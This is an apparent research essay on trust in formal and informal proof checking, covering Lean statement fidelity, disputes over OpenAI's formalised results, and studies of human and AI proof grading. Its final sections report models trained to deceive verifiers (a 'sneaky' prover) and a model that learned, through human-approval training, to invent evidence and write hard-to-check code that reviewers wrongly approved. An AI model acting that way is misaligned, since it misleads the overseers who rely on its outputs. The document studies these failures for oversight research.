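Nobody tests referees on a standard set of invalid proofs, so it is hard to compare their error rate with a kernel's. The twelve referees who reviewed the proof of the Kepler conjecture were 99% certain it was correct. If their confidence was well calibrated, about one in a hundred proofs judged with that certainty would be wrong, even after years of unusually careful reading.

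Mistakes can also persist for a long time. Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem with a proof. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that the theorem could not be true, but he had not found the faulty step in the proof, and Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013. Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, became a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

When developers fix a kernel, they can recheck every old proof. By Hales's count, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, too many for referees to reread every time someone notices a new kind of mistake. The Lean Kernel Arena shows that the repaired official kernel accepts the whole library, so none of those theorems depends on the bugs fixed in the summer, though there could still be undiscovered bugs.

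One recent comparison offers only weak evidence in Lean's favour. Buzzard notes on Xena that OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. But three papers picked at random from the release would have about a one in six chance of all lacking Lean code.

If nobody designed a proof to fool the checker, acceptance by one up-to-date kernel probably leaves less doubt about the derivation than ordinary refereeing does. When the proof comes from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, it is reasonable to ask that several current kernels with different origins accept it, that at least one of those kernels be verified, and that different people run the checks on different machines. The Riemann hypothesis proof has had nearly all of these checks, but most AI proofs have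 not.

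## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

When several kernels accept a proof, there is little doubt that it establishes its formal statement. People still have to judge statement fidelity, which is whether that statement means what they intended to ask. On Xena, Buzzard shows how easily a short statement can go wrong with this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
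```

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that, for *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. The claim looks right but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, and someone who tries will probably discover the mistake. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone excludes zero but writes "some *n*" where the theorem has "every *n*". The case *n* = 3, which goes back to Euler, is enough to prove this version. A kernel would accept that proof, and a careless reader might think it established Fermat's Last Theorem.

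### A quantifier in the Kepler proof

Experts can also write something other than what readers expect, even in a project that takes years. Hales's theorem limits the share of a large ball of radius *r* that a packing of equal balls can fill. The limit is π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where π/√18 is about 74% and the second term allows for effects at the edge of the container. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi recount an observation that Scharf made in 2017 about the number *c*. There are two ways to read the claim:

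- For every packing, there is a number *c* such that the limit holds for every *r*.
- There is a number *c* such that the limit holds for every packing and every *r*.

Hales proved the first reading, in which *c* can depend on the packing. The second is stronger because the same *c* must work for all packings. If that *c* is 10, no packing can fill more than about 84% of a container with *r* = 100. On the first reading, *c* might be 1,000 for some packing. The limit for the same container would then be above 100%, which rules out nothing.

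Kallel and El Louadi write that the intended statement requires a single constant, but Kepler's original question doesn't require one. For any given packing, *c*/*r* shrinks towards zero as *r* grows, whatever *c* is, so the first version already shows that no packing fills more than π/√18 of infinite space. The second version matters for limits on containers of a particular size, and Scharf followed Hales's argument to calculate a constant that works for every packing. Whether the original statement was a mistake therefore depends on which question the reader wanted answered.

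### What a derivation cannot establish

In 1988 James Fetzer, writing about software, gave a general reason why formal proof cannot settle questions like this. A derivation relates formal objects to each other, such as the text of a program and a written specification of what it should do. A running computer is not a formal object, so no derivation can show that it behaves as the text prescribes. Showing that requires evidence from observation.

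Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics by putting an informal question in place of the computer. Mathematicians learn what a conjecture means from papers, seminars, examples and usage, and none of these is a formal object either. If we try to check the match with a second formalisation, we get a regress:

1. Suppose we want a formal proof that the formal statement S means the same as the informal question Q.
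2. Such a proof can only relate formal objects, so we first write Q in formal language as S′.
3. We may now be able to prove that S and S′ are equivalent. But this tells us about Q only if S′ means the same as Q, which is the kind of question we started with.
4. A third formalisation would raise the question again. The regress ends only when somebody judges, without a proof, that one of the formal statements matches Q.

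A second formalisation can still be useful. If two people independently formalise the same conjecture, and their statements are proved equivalent in Lean, then any mistake in one must also be in the other. This is the same kind of evidence as having a second kernel check a proof. It also helps to derive a consequence that is easier to read, as volunteers did when they combined the Riemann hypothesis proof with a proof of Robin's inequality.

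### Could a machine judge the match?

The regress shows that no formal proof can establish that a formal statement matches what was meant. It does not show that nobody can mechanise the judgement even in principle, as Kallel and El Louadi conclude, because human experts do not establish the match by formal proof either. They read the paper and the code, try some examples and form an opinion. A language model can do the same, and people can measure how often it is wrong. Commelin told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* in October 2026 that matching a statement to its source "needs human experts to read the Lean code". That may be good advice about current tools, but Fetzer's argument does not show that it will always hold.

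Machines already do part of this work. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,615 mathematical problems stated in Lean, including 1,029 open research conjectures. Every contribution needs a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Reviewers also use language models to compare the code with the source, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the statements it settles, they mostly find that the formalization was wrong.

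This is because a prover is more likely to settle easy statements than hard ones. Suppose someone has accidentally made 20 of a thousand open conjectures easy by misstating them. A prover might settle all 20 and only ten of the genuine ones. Two-thirds of its successes would then be worthless, even though 98% of the statements were correct. The project's maintainers therefore inspect the statement by hand whenever someone settles an open conjecture. A wrong statement doesn't always spoil the result, though. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 included an extra assumption by mistake, but the AI system Aristotle found a proof that did not use it.

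When the same model writes a formal statement and then reviews it, it may misread the source in the same way both times. It is also hard to know how far to trust a machine's judgement about new mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi point out that researchers score translation systems against pairs of informal and formal statements that people have already matched, so a good score does not guarantee a correct match for a question nobody has paired. But we face the same problem with human experts, whom we trust on new questions because of how they did on old ones. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) take the sensible view that scores like those from FormalAlign, which rate how well a formal statement matches its source, may reduce the work of human review but do not by themselves establish that the two mean the same.

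### When the question itself is unclear

Sometimes the informal question has no settled meaning for the formal statement to match. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, which relates the numbers of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*) of a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a square picture frame gives 0. Euler had solids without holes or cavities in mind but lacked the concepts to exclude the others. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples and arguments to find a suitable definition.

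DeMillo and Lipton infer that definitions for truly interesting theorems will never be certified as correct, and that formal provers will always report failure. The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, since experts agreed on its formal statement without having a proof. Formalisation can also reveal that a question is unclear. In problem 978, Erdős asked whether a certain kind of polynomial of degree *k* takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. For some of these polynomials, the (*k* − 2)th power of the same prime divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. Firsching and colleagues report that several attempts to write the problem in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, including one that rules out such polynomials. Its published wording now includes these conditions.

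### How often statements go wrong

In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model could translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly into the language of Isabelle. Models are much better now, so this figure is only of historical interest. Human experts also make mistakes. Guoxin Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that up to 38.5% of the expert-written formal statements they examined contained errors of meaning. We should therefore compare an AI system's error rate with that of experts, not with zero.

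For research problems, the most detailed record of wrong formal statements comes from Formal Conjectures, whose contributors had fixed 291 by May 2026. Firsching and colleagues sort the causes into three levels: the source was clear but the translation was wrong, the source left out a detail, or the source itself was wrong. Two kinds of translation error made up 83% of the fixes. Dividing 291 by the collection's size, 2,615, gives 11%, but this isn't an error rate, because the collection has changed over time and some mistakes may remain undiscovered. It is also weak evidence about AI in particular, since people wrote the early statements by hand and most recent ones with AI tools.

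梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*, mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements with counterexamples, vacuously true theorems, and unsound axioms. One faulty statement can produce several findings, so the total isn't an error rate, but it suggests that compiling is a poor test of whether a statement is right.

OpenAI's October release shows a cruder mismatch. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that corollary impressive in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and it seems to Buzzard that the company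 published before some of the formalisations were complete. Someone who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume, wrongly, that the code covers its main theorem.

The other 252 or so may have subtler problems. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the release's informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". Quanta Magazine reports that a handful of the Lean statements had technical issues, which were easy to fix. Commelin had the impression, but had not confirmed, that some code proved weaker statements than the papers claimed.

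### Short statements with private definitions

OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was more careful. It presents results on ten long-standing problems, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The code has no unproved steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statements are in separate files, so a reviewer doesn't have to search for them among the proofs.

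Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up about 21.6 million bytes and the statements about 57,000. A reviewer who trusts the kernel has to read only the statements, which make up 0.26% of the code. The longest statement file has fewer than 11,000 bytes. The one for a problem about von Neumann algebras has 223 lines, which a suitably qualified reader could read in an afternoon.

But the statements are harder to review than their length suggests. They contain 38 theorems and introduce 218 definitions. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems, while the one on multicolour Ramsey numbers has only three definitions. Reviewers can rely on definitions from Mathlib because many people have already read and used them, but someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare each new definition with the standard notion. Some new definitions were probably unavoidable,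 because Mathlib lacks many notions researchers use. On Xena, Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The release's metadata lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI system did the review. OpenAI recorded no review by a human expert, though someone at the company may have read the statements.

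People who checked a long proof used to check its statement too, because they could not follow the argument without understanding the objects it was about. Kallel and El Louadi argue that once a kernel checks the proof, reviewing the statement becomes a separate job that might not get done. That job is also less rewarding, since the reviewer does not learn the technique of the proof.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

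One of the ten August results soon led to a dispute about this kind of review. Mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra, which is an algebra of infinite matrices, from any group. Two different groups can produce the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that a group with two special properties never shares its algebra with a different group.

The first property is ICC (infinite conjugacy classes). It requires the group to be infinite and every element *g* except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements *hgh*⁻¹ for *h* in the group. The second is Kazhdan's property (T). It concerns how a group can act by rotations and reflections on a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Roughly, if the group barely moves some arrow of length 1, there must be an arrow of length 1 that it doesn't move at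 all.

*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains how OpenAI's counterexample works. Each group combines a commutative group *D* with another group *H* that moves the elements of *D* around. The group's algebra depends on *D* only through a certain probability space and the way *H* moves that space's points, so it loses some information about how the elements of *D* combine. OpenAI's model kept *H* the same and used two versions of *D*. In one, combining any element with itself gives the identity, while in the other, some elements give the identity only when four copies are combined. *H* has no elements of this second kind, so the two combined groups are different, but they have the same algebra.

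A day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen published a critique. According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and argued that one of the groups contains central elements, which commute with everything. A central element has no conjugates except itself, so a group with such an element besides the identity cannot be ICC. Nielsen also argued that the group lacks property (T), and offered three possible explanations for why Lean had accepted the proof:

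1. The code's definition of property (T) does not match Kazhdan's.
2. The proof covers only part of the group.
3. The group in the code is not the one in the accompanying text.

The second explanation would require a kernel bug, because the kernel checks that the proof covers what the statement claims. The third would not matter, because the conjecture is false if suitable groups exist, whether or not the text describes them correctly. Kallel and El Louadi regard this case as the hardest kind of mismatch to check, because they think a reviewer cannot settle it by reading the statement alone. But for an existence claim, reading the statement and its definitions is enough if the kernel is sound. They also report that the statement explicitly includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way.

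The other definitions also need review, and property (T) shows what that involves. Kallel and El Louadi raise a question about its definition, without calling it a defect. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the code considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Excluding the others could make the property easier to satisfy, but for countable groups like these the restriction is harmless. If a countable group fails the property's condition on some Hilbert space, however large, it also fails on a separable subspace, meaning one with a countable set of points that can approximate every point. Every universe contains a copy of each separable Hilbert space. This settles only one of the 22 definitions in the file.

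Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and that code compiled too, but this can't settle the dispute. If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove both a statement and its negation, so the two pieces of code must be about different groups or use different definitions.

A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent mistake in its group theory. People also questioned its origin, since the text seemed machine-generated. By 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi had found no specialist who had read the 223 lines and publicly explained what they mean. Weisstein lists the conjecture as disproved in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, but on 13 September the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the critique's abstract, which ends by asserting that the conjecture "remains open".

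The conjecture is false even if the critique is right, because Zhou found a different counterexample. It keeps *D* and *H* the same and changes only how *H* moves the elements of *D*. GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Lean checked selected parts, while Zhou checked the whole argument and thanks another mathematician for reading the manuscript carefully. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T), which contradicts the critique. The evidence therefore favours OpenAI on whether its own groups work, although a published review of the definitions would be better evidence.

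### Verified software with the wrong specification

In software, the formal statement is the specification, and it can also be too easy to meet. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

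In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three distributed systems (systems that run on several computers at once) that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found no bugs in the verified protocols that coordinate the computers, but the proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about the interface between verified and unverified code.

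A proof can also leave out something that turns out to matter. Researchers had proved that an attacker cannot learn the key that devices agree on under WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, but the proof did not cover when a device installs that key. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed how to exploit this omission without learning the key. The attacker tricks a device into installing the same key again, which resets a counter whose values must never repeat, and can then decrypt some messages.

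The verified operating-system core seL4 has a proof that programs cannot leak information to each other through stored data, but the proof does not cover leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from common processors by measuring how long operations take. The attacks did not refute any theorem about seL4, but they made the gap between the theorem and complete secrecy much more important. The 2026 fault in Lean's runtime is a newer example of a false assumption, because the proof about the compression program relied on the runtime working.

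One of the August results could affect real security because it concerns the closest vector problem, which underlies some of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The formal statement has 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. The proof shows that the problem is hard only as "hard" is defined there, so Kallel and El Louadi recommend reviewing the definitions before relying on the result in cryptography.

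### Making statements easier to review

One remedy is to build statements from shared library definitions. Every theorem that uses a definition also tests it, because a wrong definition tends to make well-known theorems unprovable. Avigad and colleagues want a comprehensive, high-quality library that covers the frontiers of research, and they warn that a lousy formalisation of existing results is worse than none. Writing such a library by hand would be slow. Tau Ceti is an experiment in having AI systems write one while people direct and review the plans. But reviewing a plan does not ensure that each definition is right, and Tau Ceti contains the definitions of the sporadic groups that concerned Buzzard.

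Small test theorems can help check a new definition. In Formal Conjectures, contributors prove simple facts that should follow if a definition is right, and these tests, together with supporting results, make up about 24% of the statements. Trying *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 would have revealed the problem in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Separate statement files like those in the August release also make review easier, because a tool such as Comparator can confirm that a long proof establishes exactly the statement in a short file.

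None of this helps unless someone reads the file. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals require a named expert to certify each formal statement and that, where possible, institutions pay for the work. They also want companies to disclose how many problems they attempted, who reviewed the statements, and which definitions are not from a standard library. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar checklist.

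Kallel and El Louadi suggest four levels of assurance for formal results. At the first, only a kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the statements are also in separate files for others to audit. At the third, a named expert has audited the statement, and at the fourth, someone has argued in print that it matches the informal question. They place the August release at the second level. Reaching the third could take a specialist days, while OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions used about $2,000 of computing at its list prices.

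## Experiments on how well people check proofs and AI outputs

Specialists who audit formal statements and people who review AI output without a formal proof both make judgements that no kernel can check. Education researchers have studied how reliable such judgements are by giving mathematicians short proofs to assess, and AI researchers have done so by asking people to tell correct AI output from incorrect output, with and without help.

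### Mathematicians judging short proofs

In *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students while they judged whether six short proofs were valid. One proof relied on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but about 45% of the students accepted it.

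The mathematicians agreed much less about the three proofs that had no clear mistake. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had labelled "The Real Thing", and the group split six to six over an argument from calculus. One who doubted the calculus argument could not tell how its author defined *e* and the logarithm. Another thought it was probably valid but had a lot of assumptions "hidden under the hood".

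The eye movements help explain why the mathematicians did better than the students on the flawed proofs. The mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, and especially where a step needed a reason that the text did not give. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at the formulae.

Neither group skimmed a proof before reading it closely. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line after half of their reading time had passed. Yet in a later survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that when they read a proof in a respected journal, they often skim it first. Critics objected that the proofs in the experiment were too short to need skimming. In response, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) repeated the test with whole research papers and again found no evidence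 of skimming. Mathematicians' accounts of how they check proofs are therefore not a reliable guide to what they do.

People may also read a proof in much the same way whatever their goal. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between people told to check a proof and people told to understand it.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 109 research mathematicians, who disagreed substantially about whether to accept one argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians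 had raised. Different standards for what a proof may leave out therefore explain the disagreement better than oversight does, because mathematicians who had overlooked the problem should have been persuaded once it was pointed out. But a survey about a single argument can't show how often mathematicians disagree about proofs.

A later study suggests that mathematicians usually agree about ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about whether a visual argument and a computer-assisted one were proofs, and they knew that many colleagues might not share their view.

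In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a student or a fellow mathematician had written them. This can be reasonable, since an expert who skips a step probably knows how to fill it in. That assumption is much less safe for an AI system, because a model that can write like an expert may still be unable to justify the step.

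Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and found that referees sometimes disagree about whether an argument has substantial gaps. The editors valued peer review but did not think it guarantees correctness.

### Grading proofs written by AI

Much larger samples of human judgements now exist, because AI developers need people to grade proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience of high-level competitions marked 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them.

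If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5%. This calculation treats wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a proof as equally likely, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs. If every disagreement came from an overlooked error, each judge would have missed about 8% of the flawed proofs, and about one in eight accepted proofs would be flawed. The truth probably lies between these two estimates, unless both judges missed some of the same errors. Double grading cannot detect those errors because the judges would still agree.

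People find it harder to judge a proof's logic than its final result. *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, had several people independently grade answers to 18 questions, giving 144 pairs of judgements. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time about whether the answer contained incorrect logic. They gave the same overall grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Question authors do most of the benchmark's grading and may be more consistent, since they know their own problems better than these graders did.

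Grading research-level proofs carefully takes experts a lot of time. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its first batch, in early 2026, was not formally graded, and the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about one of the proofs from Google DeepMind's system.

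For the second batch, the organisers had 30 expert referees grade 39 solutions to ten problems. Each solution was at most 12 pages long, and two or three referees judged it without knowing which of four AI systems had written it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that at least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the problems.

Many of the solutions explained routine steps in detail but rushed through the hardest ones. Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. This pattern can mislead a reader short of time, because spot checks of the detailed passages would find nothing wrong.

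AI graders are much cheaper. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if all three AI judges accepted it, and the result differed from a human grader's verdict on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed 40 of these disagreements without knowing which verdict was the human's, and it agreed with the human on 22 and with the AI judges on 18. Some of the disagreements were about whether a competition answer may cite a classical theorem without proving it. This is a question of standards, like the one that divided the mathematicians in 2013, and a more capable grader cannot settle it just by reading more carefully.

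Other measures can make AI graders look more reliable than they are. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average marks that an automatic grader gave to 14 AI models correlated at 0.96 and 0.93 with human experts' marks on two sets of problems. But averages can match closely even when many individual marks are wrong, and the grader sometimes missed high-level errors in logic. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), another automatic grader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. That grader was based on OpenAI's o3 and made more mistakes on o3's proofs than on other models' proofs.

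### How machine proofs differ from human ones

Researchers can also study whether people can follow AI proofs by measuring the proofs themselves. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared AI-written Lean proofs with human ones by how they use intermediate claims. Lean turns each proof into a proof term, a tree of steps that Lean's kernel checks. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps to prove and the proof needs it three times. Proving it once and naming it avoids two copies, or 40 steps, and adds about four. Naming a claim that the proof uses only once makes the proof slightly longer.

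Aryal removed all such claims by cut elimination, looked for repeated pieces, and calculated how much space one could save by naming them. The study then measured how much of this saving the author's own claims could provide. It covered 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's mathematics library, Math Inc's sphere-packing proofs, Mathlib, and two human research efforts:

| Collection | Share of available compression used | Share used in proofs without automation | Proofs that their own claims make longer |
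|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Math Inc's sphere packing | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The third column leaves out proofs that call automated tactics, such as arithmetic solvers. These tactics write long, repetitive certificates into the proof term, and no author can name a piece inside one. Without these proofs, the gap between people and AI is smaller but still clear. Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation.

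Contributors to Mathlib review and shorten proofs before accepting them, so the less polished human research projects are an important comparison. On some measures OpenAI's proofs look no worse than the proofs in those projects. For example, they leave about as many assumptions unused.

The percentages also overstate the difference, because most proofs contain little repetition. Aryal's averages imply that an OpenAI proof term is typically about 11% larger than the most compact version the method found, compared with about 5% for the human research projects and 2% for Mathlib. A reader might barely notice this. Aryal also measured proof terms, whereas people normally read the source code. Mathlib's proof that a particular 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1 has a term of 561,653 steps, which better naming would reduce to 21,052. But a tactic generated the repetition, so it does not burden someone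 reading the source.

The measure also doesn't capture the use of general lemmas, one of the main ways mathematicians make proofs easier to follow. It counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical, but a good lemma is often a general statement that applies to several different cases. A proof could do well on Aryal's measure and still lack the general lemma that would make it clear.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models write proofs in ordinary language for all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had already established at each point. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. They then compared the earlier results, definitions and axioms cited in each proof with those cited in Thomas Heath's English edition.

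Two Opus proofs of the same proposition shared, on average, about 68% of the items that either one cited, while an Opus proof and Heath's shared only about 37%. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, against 13% of Heath's. The models tended to work from definitions and axioms where Euclid used a theorem he had already proved. For instance, Proposition 5.18 says that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. Euclid proves it by contradiction, citing three earlier theorems, while the AI proof uses none of them and works directly from the definition of proportion. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference.

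Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves definitions and axioms implicit. The AI proofs were also longer. Their averages ranged from 375 words for GPT-6 Astra to 702 for Fable, compared with 314 for Heath. The study included only one human version, Heath's, so it can't show how much two human authors would differ. Three runs of the same model resemble one another, as expected, but runs of different models were also generally more alike than AI and human proofs.

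The study also used people to check an AI judge's work. The judge flagged errors in 29 of the 1,395 Opus proofs. Two human experts reviewed these, along with a sample of the proofs that took a different route from Heath's, and settled on 26 errors. They did not review the proofs that the judge had classed as close to Heath's, so they may have missed some errors. The judge found no errors in the proofs from the two newer models.

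Li and colleagues suggest that proofs which keep returning to distant foundations are harder to read, but neither they nor Aryal tested any readers. The effect could depend on the reader. An expert reading a proof from definitions has to go through familiar material again, but such a proof may suit a beginner who does not yet know the theorems it avoids.

In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition by how well each proof explained it, and found extremely high agreement. Researchers could use the same method with AI proofs included and test whether compression or citation patterns predict the rankings.

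### Training AI systems to be checkable

Developers can try to train models to write readable solutions, instead of measuring readability afterwards. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school-level mathematics problems, which today's models solve easily. They first found that training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking heavily optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

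The researchers then trained a strong model, the prover, together with a weaker one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the process repeats.

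The verifier gradually became harder to deceive. People played no part in the training, but as it went on, they also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, while the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for them to judge. At least on simple problems, then, writing that a weak program can check was also easier for people to check. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

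The sneaky prover is useful for training, but it also shows that a process that teaches one model to be clear can teach another to be convincingly wrong.

### Help from critiques and debates

Another approach is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people spot about 50% more flaws in summaries. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

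After the judges for the Open Proof Corpus had checked several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues also gave them AI-written summaries of possible problems, without a verdict. The judges said that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. They did not start to agree with the AI model's own verdicts more often, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to it. However, they only reported becoming more accurate, and the eye-tracking studies give reason to be careful with self-reports.

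How the help is presented also affects how much people rely on it. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking whether AI-written claims were true. An AI assistant improved their accuracy overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

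In an early experiment on debate, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people written arguments for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy. Later experiments, which let the debate run for several rounds, had better results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

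These results are partly due to the debaters being able to quote from the story. A short verified quotation can settle a question about a text, but a long chain of reasoning often has no equivalent, and its steps may all look plausible.

In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, about which people already had strong opinions. Judges did about 10% better with two AI systems arguing opposite sides than with one adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics. The two 2026 experiments mentioned earlier, one in which debate helped people and one in which their biases affected who won, may therefore both be right, because debate can improve judgements on average and still leave some judges with predictable weaknesses.

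### When approval rises faster than correctness

AI developers often have people rate answers, then reward the model for answers that those people would rate highly. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects people's ability to check the model's answers. They gave reviewers three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and solutions to programming problems, which came from a model before and after this training.

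The training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. On the reading questions, the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and that failed less often on the simple tests people tended to write.

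Reviewers with more time would probably have done better, and the models are now old. But the researchers had not set out to make the model deceptive. It had only learned what these reviewers approved of, yet it partly resembled Kirchner's sneaky prover, which was rewarded for deception.

### Checking at work

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know which outputs are correct. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

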